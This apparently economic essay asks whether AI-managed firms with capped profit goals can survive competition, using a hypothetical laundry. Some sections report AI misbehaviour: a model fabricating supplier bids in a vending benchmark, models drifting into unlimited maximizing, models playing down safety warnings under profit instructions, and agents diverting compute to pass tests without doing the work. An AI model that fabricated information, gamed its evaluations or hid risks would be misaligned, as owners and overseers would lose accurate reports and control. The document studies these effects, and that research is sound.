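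A public mission doesn't give a company a stopping point either. Both companies have promised to benefit humanity, and more benefit is always better than less, so a board that took the promise literally would have a mandate to maximize benefit instead of profit. It may have a stronger reason to expand than a board that thinks only of profit. Amodei argues that stopping development would deprive people of AI's benefits or leave the technology to authoritarian states, and that Anthropic has to show it can be both careful and commercially successful. By that reasoning, revenue serves Anthropic's mission, and there is no level at which the company should stop trying to earn more.

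## Whether firms that do not maximize survive

Suppose a family owns 80% of Larkfield and likes the cap on its profit. The firm has no debts and needs no new money, so no judge, bidder or venture fund can make it expand. Premise 5 is that it will still lose ground to competitors that earn as much as they can.

Losing ground could mean going out of business or staying the same size while others grow. Suppose Larkfield is one of ten equal laundries in a region, the other nine double in size every ten years, and demand grows enough to keep them all busy. After thirty years Larkfield washes as many sheets as before, but its share of the work has fallen from 10% to 1.4%. The family may not mind, but the result would disappoint people who hoped that most AI-run firms would have limited goals, because maximizing managers would by then run nearly all the region's laundries.

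### Profit as a test of survival

The economist Armen Alchian compared markets to natural selection in a 1950 article. He doubted that managers know enough to maximize profit and argued that economists needn't assume they do. He imagined thousands of travellers leaving Chicago on roads picked at random, when only one road has petrol stations. An economist who knows which road has them can predict where cars will still be moving, although no driver planned for it. "Realized positive profits, not maximum profits, are the mark of success and viability," he wrote, in a passage that opens a chapter of the Fraser Institute's *Do Firms Need to Maximize for the Model to Fit?* (2023).

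Larkfield passes Alchian's test as long as it covers its costs at the prices its competitors charge. Milton Friedman made a stronger claim in 1953. He argued that firms that happen to act like informed maximizers prosper and gain the resources to expand, while the others lose resources and last only with outside money. He concluded that economists can treat the surviving firms as maximizers. Friedman overlooked firms that neither expand nor shrink. Larkfield pays out its profit because its owners want the money, and it keeps enough to run the plant.

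Sidney Winter, another economist, pointed out that the argument assumes firms' habits last. A firm that chose well by luck last year may choose differently next year. The argument also assumes that other firms can copy a successful habit, which is hard if nobody knows why it works. Where competition is weak, poor habits survive. Winter and Richard Nelson later built a model in which maximizing firms won because they earned more, reinvested their earnings and outgrew the rest. That result depended on fixed prices and on every firm having the same technology.

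AI managers weaken some of Winter's objections. A written mandate stays the same until someone rewrites it, and an owner can copy it into a new firm in minutes. If selection works on firms at all, it could work faster and more precisely on AI-run ones.

### Why the best policy for owners ends in failure

Dutta and Radner (1999), in *Profit Maximization and the Market Selection Hypothesis*, reached nearly the opposite of Friedman's conclusion. In their model, a firm holds cash, its earnings vary at random around an average, and it fails if the cash runs out. The manager decides when to withdraw money for the owners, and maximizing profit means maximizing the present value of these withdrawals.

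Each extra dollar in the firm makes failure less likely, but it helps less the more cash the firm already has. At some level, a dollar is worth no more inside the firm than paid out to the owners. The best policy for the owners is therefore to withdraw nothing until the cash reaches that level, then withdraw any excess. Because the cash never rises past that level, a long enough run of losses will empty the firm, and given unlimited time, such a run is certain to happen.

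A firm that lets its cash build up can escape. Suppose it starts with cash x, keeps an average of m a year after paying its owners, and has yearly results with variance s², a measure of how widely they swing. Its chance of never failing is

1 − exp(−2mx / s²)

as long as m is above zero. If m is zero or less, the firm is sure to fail.

Suppose Larkfield's profit averages $10m a year but typically differs from that by about $4.5m, so s² is about 20 in millions of dollars squared. It has $10m in cash and has promised its shareholders a fixed $9m a year, so it keeps $1m a year on average, which is m. Then 2 × 1 × 10 / 20 = 1, and the chance of never failing is 1 − exp(−1), or 63%. Doubling either the cash or the average amount kept each year would raise that chance to 86%.

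The table compares this policy with three others, using Dutta and Radner's formula for the average time to failure. Each firm starts with a full reserve.

| Larkfield's policy | Chance of never failing | Average time until it fails |
|---|---|---|
| Pay a fixed $9m a year and keep the rest | 63% | No finite average, since most such firms never fail |
| Pay a fixed $9m and give away any cash above $10m | 0 | About 7 years |
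| Pay a fixed $9m and give away any cash above $50m | 0 | About 1,400 years |
| Promise nothing fixed and pay out any cash above $10m | 0 | About 2,200 years |

The last row is close to the best policy for owners who want a 10% return, since their ideal reserve in the model is about $9m. That firm is certain to fail eventually, but on average only after two thousand years. The firm in the first row may last forever, but it has about a one-in-three chance of failing within twenty years, while its reserve is still small. Most boards would prefer the last row. The theorem ranks policies by what happens over unlimited time, and it assumes that hotels will keep sending out their laundry throughout.

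The result also depends on whose profit the manager maximizes. Dutta and Radner considered a manager who maximizes the firm's earnings instead of the owners' withdrawals, and rejected the idea because such a manager would never pay the owners anything. An AI manager told only to earn as much as possible has roughly that goal. Unless its mandate requires dividends, it would keep the cash and outlast both Larkfield and a firm that maximizes its owners' returns.

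### Writing a bounded mandate that can absorb losses

If Larkfield's AI manager treats its mandate as a promise to pay out $10m every year, m is zero and the firm is sure to run out of cash. The mandate should have the manager pay dividends only from cash above a stated reserve.

A yearly cap on profit causes a second difficulty. Under U = min(π, 10) the manager gets no extra credit for earning $14m rather than $10m in a good year, even if it lost $4m from the reserve the year before, so it has no incentive to refill the reserve. The board could fix this by temporarily adding any shortfall in the reserve to the target. A $4m shortfall would make next year's target $14m. The goal would still be limited, because the target would return to $10m once the reserve was full.

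In the table, a reserve five times as large lasts about two hundred times as long. But idle cash attracts takeover bids, so a large reserve is safest with an owner who won't sell.

Dutta and Radner show that a manager told only to make failure as unlikely as possible would never pay the owners anything, and would choose the work with the highest average earnings relative to their variance. Each additional dollar slightly improves the odds of survival, so this goal has no limit either. A board that wants a bounded firm has to specify how much cash is enough.

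### Room to give up profit

A firm also has to attract investment to survive. Dutta and Radner argue that investors do not force every firm to maximize, because some firms are more productive than others. Suppose investors can get $1.20 of value elsewhere for each dollar they invest. Larkfield's plant cost $50m and the firm is worth $100m, so it can create $2 of value per dollar. It could promise investors $1.20 and use the other 80 cents for something else, such as a larger reserve. Only a firm that can barely offer investors $1.20 per dollar has to maximize.

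If new firms start every year and a few of them can last forever, those few accumulate, while the maximizers keep failing and their number levels off. After a very long time, nearly all the surviving firms are not maximizers. According to Dutta and Radner, this result fails only if others can copy the most productive firms instantly and without limit. AI managers make that exception more likely, because a competitor may be able to license the same system on the same day, though it can't so easily copy a site beside the hotels.

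Dutta and Radner left price competition between firms out of their main model and mention only preliminary work on it. Yet the most obvious danger to Larkfield is a larger rival that undercuts its prices. Blume and Easley (2002), in *Optimality and natural selection in markets*, found that selection favours profit-maximizing firms, although the markets in their models do not settle into the pattern economists predict by assuming that every firm maximizes profit.

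Where a few firms are large enough to affect prices, a firm can gain by hurting the others. Schaffer, in *Are profit-maximisers the best survivors?*, calls this spiteful behaviour. Suppose two laundries each earn $10m, and one cuts its prices so far that it earns $8m and its rival $5m. The price-cutter has reduced its rival's chance of survival more than its own. A bounded firm could do this unintentionally. If Larkfield lowered its prices whenever its profit rose above $10m, it would take customers from maximizing competitors that needed the revenue.

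### Companies that foundations own

In Denmark and Germany, founders have often left control of a company to a foundation, a legal body with a written purpose and no owners. The Novo Nordisk Foundation has about 28% of the shares of the drug company Novo Nordisk but 77% of the votes. The Carlsberg Foundation controls the brewer Carlsberg in a similar way. A charity holds about 94% of the German engineering company Bosch, while a separate trust has nearly all the votes. Nobody can buy these companies without the controlling body's consent, and no fund manager needs to sell within ten years.

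Steen Thomsen, an economist at Copenhagen Business School, has studied Denmark's foundation-owned companies since the 1990s. He and three co-authors reported in 2018 that these companies changed their managers less often, borrowed less and survived longer than others. Supporters of foundation ownership often quote a figure from this research that about 60% of such companies last forty years, compared with 10% of ordinary ones. Low debt leaves a company more room to absorb losses, as in Dutta and Radner's model. Studies have generally found foundation-owned companies about as profitable as investor-owned ones, which surprised economists who expected managers without demanding shareholders to become lazy. An early comparison of large Danish companies found no clear disadvantage in growth either.

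The gap in survival between foundation-owned and ordinary companies probably overstates the benefit of a foundation. Founders tend to set one up for a company that has already succeeded, while the ordinary companies include many young ones that were never going to last. An ordinary company may also disappear from the records because somebody bought it at a good price, which can't easily happen to a company that isn't for sale.

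These foundations do not seem to have bounded goals. The Novo Nordisk Foundation pays for medical research out of its income from the company, so a larger profit always means more research. In 2025, after the company's weight-loss drugs had lost ground to a competitor, the foundation demanded faster change. The company's chair and six other directors left, and the foundation's chair took over the company's board. In 2007 the Carlsberg Foundation gave up a rule that it must own most of the brewer's shares, which let the company issue new shares to help buy part of a competitor, Scottish & Newcastle. The rule did not cap profit, but it restricted growth.

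Foundation ownership is therefore good evidence that patient companies can survive and that owners can reject takeovers for decades without ruining the business. It is weaker evidence about caps on size. Like Anthropic's trust, a foundation determines who chooses the company's goal, and it could protect a cap if its charter contained one.

Some old family firms have come closer to keeping a limited goal. Kongo Gumi, a Japanese temple builder, dated its founding to 578 and stayed mainly in that trade. It borrowed to buy land in the 1980s, when Japanese prices were soaring, and debt ended its independence in 2006. Its trouble came from trying to do more than build temples, but this is only one company, remembered because it lasted so long.

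### Competition in a largely automated economy

The selection argument has more force if AI systems come to do most of the work. In Critch's 2021 scenarios, automated companies mostly trade with each other because people are too slow to deal with. They form a closed chain of production that no longer needs human customers and eventually uses up resources that people need. This would happen only if speed decided who got the business and each company depended on others in the chain. Larkfield sells to nearby hotels that want clean sheets by the afternoon. A competitor that could negotiate a thousand contracts a second would have little advantage there, unless the hotels' own buying agents preferred to deal with it.

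*Gradual Disempowerment* (Jan Kulveit and co-authors, 2025) extends the worry to governments and culture. It argues that institutions serve people partly because they need people's work, taxes and cooperation, and that this need weakens as AI replaces people. It also argues that companies and states that refuse to hand decisions to AI would fall behind those that agree. If that is right, legal protections are less reliable than they look. A foundation's charter or a family's 80% stake protects Larkfield only while courts enforce it, and a state that depended on tax from maximizing firms might lose interest in enforcing it.

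#### Machines that copy themselves

Economists have begun to model such arguments. In *Natural Selection of Artificial Intelligence* (Ely and Szentes, 2024), a machine's software decides how much of its output goes into new machines running the same software. The rest becomes goods for people. The best outcome for people is that each machine replaces itself once, but a copying error occasionally creates a machine that makes more than one new machine.

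If buyers can read the software perfectly, they pay nothing for the offspring of a machine that makes too many copies. Its owner then gives it less electricity, and its line dies out. If inspection is imperfect, small deviations can spread. Suppose buyers measure the number of copies with an error of up to 10%, and errors become steadily rarer towards that limit. They will catch a machine that makes 5% too many copies 12.5% of the time. If they destroy all the offspring of the machines they catch and let the rest multiply, its line changes by a factor of 1.05 × 0.875 = 0.92 per generation and dies out. A machine that makes 1% too many gets caught only 0.5% of the time, so its line grows by a factor of 1.01 × 0.995 = 1.005. Ely and Szentes prove that some small enough deviation always spreads, however small the inspection error, and that the only stable outcome leaves people with nothing to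 consume.

A bounded mandate could erode in the same way if an AI manager spends slightly more on growth than its instructions allow, without anyone deciding to remove the cap. But Ely and Szentes derive their result under demanding assumptions: every firm takes prices as given, production works equally well at any scale, and new firms enter until nobody earns a profit. Larkfield earns well above its cost of capital and could afford to have its manager inspected more thoroughly than the market requires. It also has one plant, and the town's hotels need only one laundry, so the manager has no room to open more there. The owners would be in more danger if the manager could start new businesses on its own.

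Self-interest also gives owners a reason to watch their AI agents. In the model of *AI Misalignment and the Limits of Market Discipline* (2026), a firm loses income when its AI agents divert computing capacity to their own ends. An agent that values the firm's main business, for instance because its revenue pays for the agent's computing, diverts less. But firms may ignore the harm their agents do to other firms. Larkfield's owners would notice if the manager wasted $1m, but might overlook it if the manager drove a competitor out of business.

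#### Farms that share their beer

Chassang (2026), in *Interactive Alignment*, asks whether AI agents can keep one another generous. The agents run farms that grow either barley or hops, and farms must trade in pairs to make beer. Each agent decides how much beer to give to people and how much to spend on getting more farms. Written principles guide these choices, much as a mandate would. Every round, 40 of the 100 farms die, and the agents that spent the most on expansion are most likely to win the replacements.

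OpenAI's GPT-6 Luna model made the decisions over 100 rounds and rewrote the principles as it went. Each set of starting principles had ten runs. All the agents began with an instruction to give people at least half the beer.

| Rule about trading partners | Beer that went to people | Offers to trade that succeeded |
|---|---|---|
| Trade with anyone | 14% | 99% |
| Refuse farms that don't promise to share | 22% | 92% |
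| Also refuse farms that are not selective about their own partners | 27% | 76% |

The strictest rule preserved sharing best, but it blocked so much trade that people received hardly more beer than under the simpler refusal. In the last twenty rounds, the share going to people averaged about 6% whatever the starting rule. Agents usually weakened the instruction to share, attached conditions to it or crowded it out with notes on which seeds grew well, rather than dropping it at once.

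Chassang also derived what happens in the long run if farms occasionally switch between sharing and selfishness. With N farms, and sharers that give away a fraction s of their beer and refuse to trade with selfish farms, sharers make up

(1 − s)^(N−1) / (1 + (1 − s)^(N−1))

of the population on average. For ten farms that give away half, this is 0.2%. Sharers do badly when they are few, because they give away beer and have hardly anyone to trade with.

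His remedy is an agent that shares and refuses partners only when enough others do the same. It supplied people with more beer, and for longer, than the other rules he tried. A bounded mandate could use the same idea. Larkfield's board might write that the order to stop expanding lapses if profit stays below $7m for two years, and returns automatically once the firm earns $10m again. A board that lifted the order by hand might never restore it.

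The farms cannot escape competition. Chassang chose a high death rate to speed up the simulation, so any farm that spends nothing on expansion soon disappears. Larkfield can stop expanding and still replace its worn-out machines, so it keeps its plant for as long as it covers its costs. The comparison fits better in an industry where firms must win an auction every few years for the right to operate.

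#### Who gets copied

An experiment with simpler agents separates whether an agent stays in business from whether its instructions spread. In *LLM Evolution in a Simple Simulated Market*, Pilgrim, Krupenye and colleagues (2026) had twenty copies of Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.6, differing only in their written instructions, solve arithmetic problems for pay. Whenever an agent went bankrupt, the researchers replaced it with a new one, whose instructions were a reworded version of those used by one of the five most profitable agents. No agent had information about how the market paid or about the possibility of bankruptcy.

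In a market that fined wrong answers, accuracy rose from 37% to 94% over 25 rounds. In one that ignored mistakes but charged for each word or part of a word an agent wrote, accuracy fell to 10%. Agents that wrote less kept more money, but those that didn't show their working got the sums wrong. The market lowered accuracy without penalizing it, by charging for the writing that accuracy depended on. Limits in a mandate could disappear in the same way. If cautious instructions also made an AI manager slower, a market that rewarded speed would remove the caution even though no customer objected to it.

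An agent with a modest positive balance stayed in this market, as Alchian would have predicted, but only the five richest had successors. Owners of AI-run firms may similarly leave a steady laundry alone but copy the mandate of the fastest-growing one when they open the next. Larkfield would then survive, but the bounded mandate would become rare among new firms. The experiment used only 20 agents, one model and one kind of task, so it shows that this can happen but gives little evidence of how often it would.

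Boudry and Friederich argue in *The Selfish Machine* that evolution can be more or less Darwinian, and that it need not produce selfish AI when people guide it, even in a ruthless market. Farmers, for example, have bred tame cattle for thousands of years. This is a good reply to the fear that AI systems will evolve to seek power on their own. It does less to show that a bounded mandate would survive, because investors would do the selecting, and many of them want growth.

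Customers might help a firm with a limited goal survive. *The Coevolution and Coexistence of Humans and AI* (2026) models AI systems that grow more slowly because they treat people well, and finds that this treatment lasts only if the people who benefit are accurate enough in supporting the systems that provide it. The hotels in Larkfield's town might prefer a laundry that won't buy up its competitors and then raise prices. They could keep it in business by paying slightly more, but only if they could check which laundries had a cap.

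## What goals AI managers are given, and whether AI makes the pressure stronger

Premise 1 is that the people who own and govern an AI-run firm can rewrite its manager's mandate. A few small businesses now have AI managers. Their owners' instructions show what kind of goal people choose when nobody forces one on them, and one case also shows what an owner did after the AI reached its target.

### A business bought to double its revenue

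In July 2026 Skyfall AI, a startup founded to build AI that can run whole companies, offered up to $1m for a small business that sells software by subscription. It set a goal of doubling the business's revenue within six months of buying it. People would sign the purchase documents, set up the system and the bank accounts, and file taxes. The AI would control pricing, marketing, customer support, finance and operations, according to PYMNTS's *An AI Is About to Become a First-Time CEO* (2026).

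Read literally, this mandate is limited. A business that starts with revenue of $50,000 a month meets the goal at $100,000, and any revenue beyond that doesn't count. But the goal ignores costs, so a manager could reach it by selling below cost or by spending more on advertising than the new customers will ever pay.

An AI manager judged only on whether revenue reaches $100,000 by a deadline can have a reason to gamble. Suppose the deadline is a month away, revenue is still $50,000, and the manager has two plans. One will certainly raise revenue to $60,000. The other has a 5% chance of reaching $100,000 and otherwise ruins the business, leaving no revenue. If only reaching the target counts, the safe plan scores zero and the gamble scores 5%, so the manager gambles. If the goal is instead to maximize min(revenue, $100,000), which gives credit for every dollar up to the target and none beyond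 it, the safe plan scores $60,000 and the gamble averages $5,000. A board that wants a bounded mandate should therefore give credit for partial success.

On 9 November Skyfall AI reported that Steve, its network of AI agents, was running three businesses it had bought (Stanciuc, 2026, *Skyfall AI launches Steve-001 to run 3 businesses it acquired*). Steve had managed two of them for over two months and the third for a week. Monthly revenue at the first had increased 2.3 times over the last quarter. The second had been shrinking for five years, but its revenue had stabilized at 3% below its level at purchase. These are the company's own figures for businesses it does not name, and the quarter may include some weeks before Steve took over.

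The first business has passed the target well before the deadline. Skyfall announced that it would spend $2m on buying five more startups, but it did not announce a new target for the first one or a level at which Steve should stop. The six months are not over, so Skyfall may still set a limit, but its plans suggest otherwise. Pasupalak told BetaKit that the opportunity was "in the trillions" (*They helped pioneer deep learning in Canada*, 2026). HotNews.ro's *Un startup oferă un milion de dolari pentru o afacere* reports that he hopes to automate businesses worth tens of millions of dollars, perhaps next year. Skyfall chose the target to prove that its system works, so meeting it gives the company a reason to expand.

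### Shops with instructions to make money

Andon Labs, a company that tests AI systems for safety, has put AI models in charge of several shops. In Anthropic's *Project Vend*, it helped set up an office shop that Claude Sonnet 3.7 ran for about a month. The instructions gave the model the task "to generate profits" by stocking popular products, and said it would go bankrupt if its balance fell below zero. Willison's *Project Vend* quotes another line telling the model not to order much more than about 30 of each product. This side constraint ruled out overstocking but set no limit on profit. On the most literal reading, a single dollar of profit would satisfy the goal, but the instructions gave the model no reason to stop there.

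In Andon's simulated business, Vending-Bench, the model is instructed to "do whatever it takes to maximize your bank account balance" over a year, according to Claude World's *Opus 4.6 on Vending-Bench* (2026). Epoch AI's *Vending-Bench 2* describes a harder version with dishonest suppliers and customers who demand refunds. A model's score is its balance at the end of the year, averaged over five runs. In February 2026 Claude Opus 4.6 set a record with an average of $8,017. By August Claude Opus 5 had reached $11,182, though it fabricated supplier bids, according to TechRepublic's *Claude Opus 5 Vending Test Shows Profit-Driven AI Risks* (2026).

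Researchers need an open-ended score to rank models on a benchmark, so this wording is weak evidence of what a real owner would choose. It may still influence real firms, because developers who compete on such scores will make their models better at making money without limit, and a model gets no credit for earning a sensible amount and then leaving the business alone.

Andon's real store, Andon Market in San Francisco, has a milder goal. The company gave an AI agent called Luna $100,000, a three-year lease and the goal of turning a profit, according to KTVU's *New store managed by AI agents opens in San Francisco*. Luna forecast a profit within three months, which the founders thought unlikely. One of them, Axel Backlund, said in Good Morning America's *This San Francisco shop is run completely by an AI agent* that their aim was to learn how AI models behave. They gave the store a profit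 goal even though they didn't need it to make money.

| Business | Instruction | Where the manager could stop | Type of mandate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Skyfall's acquired businesses | Double revenue within six months | At twice the starting revenue | Bounded as written |
| Anthropic's office shop | Generate profits without over-ordering | Not stated | Open-ended, with a side constraint |
| Vending-Bench | Maximize the balance after a year | Nowhere before the year ends | Maximizing |
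| Andon Market | Turn a profit | At the first dollar of profit | Bounded as written |

Two of the four goals are limited on paper, but both look more like milestones for a young business than like Larkfield's cap, which requires a successful laundry to stay as it is. In all four cases, the owner could change the goal at will, as in premise 1. No court, bidder or minority shareholder had to persuade these owners to prefer growth.

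### Limits on actions

Several companies now sell tools that restrain an AI manager without changing its goal. Naïve, a startup in Palo Alto, raised $28.5m in August 2026 for a platform that gives AI agents payment cards, email accounts, computing and their own companies. Before an agent acts, the platform checks the action against budgets and approval rules the developer has set. It also keeps logs that nobody can alter.

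Steve has a similar component, a policy engine, which checks each proposed action against the owner's rules. The engine then lets the action run, lets it run and notifies the owner, requires approval, or blocks it. For example, an owner could let Steve refund up to $30 on its own and require approval for anything larger.

A manager with the goal U = π and a budget of $5,000 a month is still a maximizer. But an owner could use the same tools to enforce part of a bounded mandate. Larkfield's board could turn its order to stop expanding into a rule that blocks any new lease and any purchase of machinery beyond replacements. The order would then hold even if the AI manager misread or forgot its instructions.

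AI might make the pressure stronger. Roland Pihlakas and co-authors tested language models on long, simple tasks that involved keeping a quantity near a target or balancing several goals. The models often did this well for a while, then started pushing one quantity up without limit, and they seldom recovered. The tasks were far simpler than running a laundry, and some runs stayed on target to the end. Still, an AI manager told to hold profit at $10m might become a maximizer even if nobody changed its mandate. Blocking a lease would contain this kind of failure better than an instruction in the manager's prompt.

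Such rules also have gaps. Steve's policy engine applies rules learned over time as well as the owner's, and Steve can rewrite its own code and tests within the owner's limits. An owner who wants a cap should make sure no learned rule can loosen it. Platforms that set up companies for agents make it easier for a manager to start a second business, so Larkfield's rule would need to cover new companies as well as new plants.

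### What the model's vendor decides

Most owners of AI-run firms will rent their AI manager from a company such as OpenAI or Anthropic. They can edit its instructions, but not the training that shaped its behaviour. Park, an economist at the Bank for International Settlements, asks in *Behavioural feasible set* (2026) how much this training limits what a firm can get a model to recommend.

He used 20 business decisions with two options each and varied the circumstances, for instance by adding a crisis or pressure from competitors. He then checked whether a model's preferred option changed. If a model picks option B with probability p under neutral wording, the smallest shift in its behaviour that could make it favour A is

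−½ ln(4p(1 − p))

on a standard measure of the distance between two probability distributions. For p = 0.9 this is 0.51, for p = 0.99 it is 1.61 and for p = 0.999 it is 2.76. A strong preference is therefore much harder to reverse than a moderate one.

Park tested Meta's open Llama model before and after the training that gives a model its values. The trained version was much less able to change its recommendation, even when a change was justified. OpenAI's and Anthropic's models were at least roughly as rigid. Training also changed which stakeholders a model favoured, so a firm that adopts a model takes on some of the vendor's priorities.

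Premise 1 therefore needs a qualification. Owners can rewrite a mandate, but the vendor's training limits how closely the manager will follow the new text. That limit does little to protect a bounded mandate. A well-trained model may refuse to hide a safety fault for profit, but it has no reason to refuse when Larkfield's owners ask it to open an ordinary second laundry.

### What a profit instruction does to judgment

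*The Profit Alignment Problem* (So, 2026) tested whether ordinary business language changes how a model treats warnings. Eight models from eight companies acted as financial assistants at a fictional manufacturer with revenue of $85m. In each trial, a model read one document containing an unclear warning, along with reassurance from the company's own expert. In one document, workplace accidents had risen from one to two to four over three quarters, but the safety coordinator noted that they were still below the level that regulators count. The others described a cluster of near misses on one shift and a chemical whose irritation score fell exactly between two warning labels.

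The experiment used three versions of the instructions. The first gave the models no business goal. The second stated that their main objective was to maximize profitability, and that they would be evaluated on avoiding two mistakes, escalating routine matters and missing serious ones. The third added the costs of both mistakes. There were 3,600 trials, 1,200 for each version. Three AI models scored the answers, and one of them, Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash, was also among the eight models tested.

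| Outcome | No goal | Told to maximize profit |
|---|---|---|
| Model recommended informing the board | 74.4% | 60.5% |
| Reasoning used profit as an argument for escalating | 56.0% | 46.1% |
| Reasoning used profit as an argument for dismissing the risk | 24.2% | 36.1% |

The share of answers that dismissed the risk rose by 6.8 percentage points. With costs listed on both sides, it rose by 5.4 points, and 66.0% of answers recommended informing the board. The models mentioned the risk in more than 99% of cases, so they rarely overlooked it. Models with a profit goal also rated the same facts as less serious, and some called a warning minor, which almost no model without a profit goal did.

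The average hides large differences between models. OpenAI's o4-mini and xAI's Grok 3 Mini dismissed risks over 15 points more often under the profit instruction, while Claude Haiku 4.5 and the models from Google and Alibaba hardly changed. A firm's choice of model may therefore matter more than the wording of its mandate. The results also come from cases that So deliberately chose to be borderline. When a danger was obvious, every model escalated it, whatever goal it had been given.

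A second experiment compared different goals without the advice about escalation. Telling models to maximize growth or efficiency raised dismissals of warnings by 9.7 points, and a plain profit goal raised them by 8.3. "Sound business judgment", which does not call for maximizing anything, raised them by 7.2 points, too close to the profit goal's effect to tell the two apart. A safety goal had almost no effect. The experiment did not test a capped profit goal, but these results suggest that removing the word "maximize" might not be enough. A cap could still help once a manager reaches it. Under a $10m cap, a manager that has already earned $10m gains nothing by dismissing a warning to save money, whereas one at $8m does.

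The drop in escalation could also make a maximizing mandate harder to reverse. Suppose Larkfield's board lifts the cap and relies on the AI manager's reports to judge whether this was wise. If the manager reports fewer problems, the directors will have less reason to restore the cap, even if the risks have grown.

### A manager without slack

Managerial slack is one of the main reasons human-run companies don't maximize profits. Bertrand and Mullainathan found that American managers protected from takeovers opened and closed fewer plants, apparently because they preferred a quiet life. An AI manager has no leisure to protect and no fear of confronting a union, so a firm that tells it to maximize profits may come closer to doing so.

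This raises the value of removing a cap. Suppose Larkfield's two plants would earn $15m a year under an AI manager but only $13m under human managers. A bidder would pay $135m in total, including the usual 30% premium and $5m of costs. If the bidder could only hire human managers, the firm would be worth $130m to it and the bid would lose $5m. With the AI manager, the firm would be worth $150m and the bid would make $15m.

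Slack also makes firms that don't want to grow less noticeable. When every laundry in a region has managers who let some opportunities pass, it is hard to tell a deliberate limit from ordinary caution. If competitors' AI managers take every profitable site they can, the one Larkfield leaves unused will stand out.

But there are fewer ways to create value by taking over an AI-run firm. A raider who buys a badly managed company can replace lazy managers and cut waste. If an AI manager already runs Larkfield's plant as cheaply as anyone could, the raider can recover the cost of the bid only by changing the firm's mandate. AI may therefore reduce takeovers in general while making firms with limited goals more attractive than other targets.

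AI managers may inherit slack from human managers. Nikolov, Schuerhoff and Wagner (2025), in *AI in Corporate Governance*, trained a machine on many companies' investment and financing decisions to see whether it could recover the goal behind them. It learned from the managers to underestimate the shadow cost of capital, roughly the return that money tied up in the firm ought to earn. The bias remained after the researchers allowed for financing difficulties and for social and environmental aims.

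A manager with this bias would treat a 10% cost of capital as if it were, say, 8%, and build a plant that returned 9%. Jensen blamed human managers for the same kind of overexpansion. Some AI managers may thus inherit a preference for size from the people they learned from. This is a problem for an owner who wants to maximize the firm's value, and a worse one for an owner who wants to keep the firm small. Nikolov and his colleagues also propose a way to correct the bias.

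### Changing a goal by editing a sentence

Etsy had to bring in a new chief executive and close a team to give up its old goals. Larkfield's new owner would only have to replace min(π, 10) with π, delete the order to stop expanding and remove any rule that enforced it.

Restoring the cap would be just as easy, but a new owner who had paid $135m for Larkfield would not want to, because the firm would be worth only $100m with the cap back. The ease of editing also helps shareholders who don't want to buy the firm. An activist can ask the board to lift the cap for a trial year, which is much harder to refuse than a request to replace the management, and the extra profit would then be an argument against restoring it.

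A good simulation could make a buyer more confident before it bids. Steve plans with a software model, built from the business's records, that estimates how prices and advertising affect sales. In the earlier example, a bidder who gave the second plant a 60% chance of success valued the gap at $30m, less than the $35m it would have to pay in premium and costs. If a simulation raised that estimate to 80%, the gap would be worth $40m and the bid would be profitable. But a better forecast could just as easily lower the estimate, and a hostile bidder would not have Larkfield's private records to build the simulation from.

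AI may also speed up what happens after a sale. Skyfall asked for sellers on 20 July 2026 and had two businesses running on Steve within about seven weeks. Both were tiny, and a laundry with machines, vans and workers would take longer.

The greatest change may come at firms too small to interest investors. PYMNTS suggests that AI could remove much of the management cost that makes small acquisitions expensive. Suppose a one-person software business earns $150,000 a year before paying anyone to run it. A buyer who has to hire a manager for $100,000 keeps $50,000 a year, which is worth $500,000 at a 10% return. A buyer whose AI manager costs $20,000 keeps $130,000, worth $1.3m.

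Many such businesses already have a limited goal in practice, because their owners want a steady income and no staff to manage. No one can force these owners to sell. But when they retire, a buyer with an AI manager can outbid a successor who wants to run the business the same way, and that buyer may want growth. Skyfall was looking for this kind of business, run by its owner or by no more than five workers.

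### Fewer employees and better records

AI could also weaken the pressure to grow. Employees at OpenAI and Anthropic hold valuable shares, and those at OpenAI helped to defeat a board that had dismissed the chief executive, partly by threatening to leave for Microsoft. An AI manager owns no shares and cannot resign to join another company. If AI agents replaced most of a company's researchers, fewer people inside it would profit from growth, and it would have less need to pay scarce staff in stock.

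The effect depends on whom the AI replaces. People on fixed wages often like a firm that stays as it is, and some would defend it against a new owner. If AI replaced Larkfield's staff, the firm would lose people with an interest in a stable plant. Skyfall planned to give any workers at the business it bought a "generous departure package", which would also remove the people most likely to object to a change of direction. A company that paid its staff in shares would instead lose people who push for growth.

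Clear records are probably the stronger counterweight. An outsider can't check whether a human chief executive intends to stop at $10m. Larkfield could publish its mandate, have an auditor compare it with the instructions the AI manager received, and keep every change in a log that nobody can alter. That would help the hotels that might pay a little more for a laundry with a cap. It would also make it practical for the company to issue debt that converts into shares if it abandons its goal, because a lender could see the day somebody lifted the limit.

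A log of this kind detects a change but does not prevent one, and it makes the cap easier for a hostile shareholder to quote in court. A record of instructions may be more reliable than a record of judgments, because in So's experiment a profit goal changed how seriously the models rated the same facts. An auditor who relied on the manager's own risk ratings could therefore miss the problem.

### An agent that disobeys

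Gabor Pinter, also at the Bank for International Settlements, examines a different way in which an owner's goal can fail. In his *AI Misalignment and the Limits of Market Discipline* (2026), owners want profit and hand computing capacity to an AI agent. The agent spends some of it on an unauthorized task, such as passing tests of its performance without doing the work they measure. If the firm has capacity A and the agent diverts b of it, the agent chooses b to maximize

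m × Π(A − b) + f(b)

where Π is the firm's profit, f(b) is the score the agent gets from the unauthorized task, and m is the share of profit that people can expect to keep after a possible economy-wide disaster. The score grows more slowly as b increases.

Suppose Larkfield's manager has 100 units of capacity. Each unit put to useful work adds 1 point of profit, and diverting b units adds f(b) = 20 ln(1 + b/10) points to the manager's score. One more diverted unit then adds about 20/(10 + b) points. With no risk of disaster, the manager keeps diverting units until this gain falls to the 1 point of profit each one gives up, which happens at b = 10.

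Pinter's main result is that markets restrain this diversion. When many agents divert capacity, workers have fewer useful AI services to use, so firms want fewer workers and wages fall. Each remaining unit of useful work then earns more. If it earns 1.25 points, the manager diverts only 6 units. But diversion also makes a disaster more likely, which lowers the share of profits the manager expects people to keep. If it expects them to keep only 80%, useful work is worth 0.8 points and the manager diverts 15 units. An economy can settle at a low or high level of diversion, depending on which effect is stronger.

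Pinter asked leading AI models for plausible values, and their central estimates implied little diversion for now. This is weak evidence, because the models were guessing about systems like themselves. He also finds that checking agents more closely may not help if firms add it to their existing spending, because when every firm does so, wages rise, useful work becomes less profitable, and part of the gain disappears. Moving some money from computing capacity to checking can still help.

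The model is about whether agents obey their owners. In it, owners always want profit and the agents' objective never changes, so it cannot show whether owners would replace a limited goal with a maximizing one. Market discipline works on Pinter's agent only because the agent cares about profit, and a cap weakens that motive.

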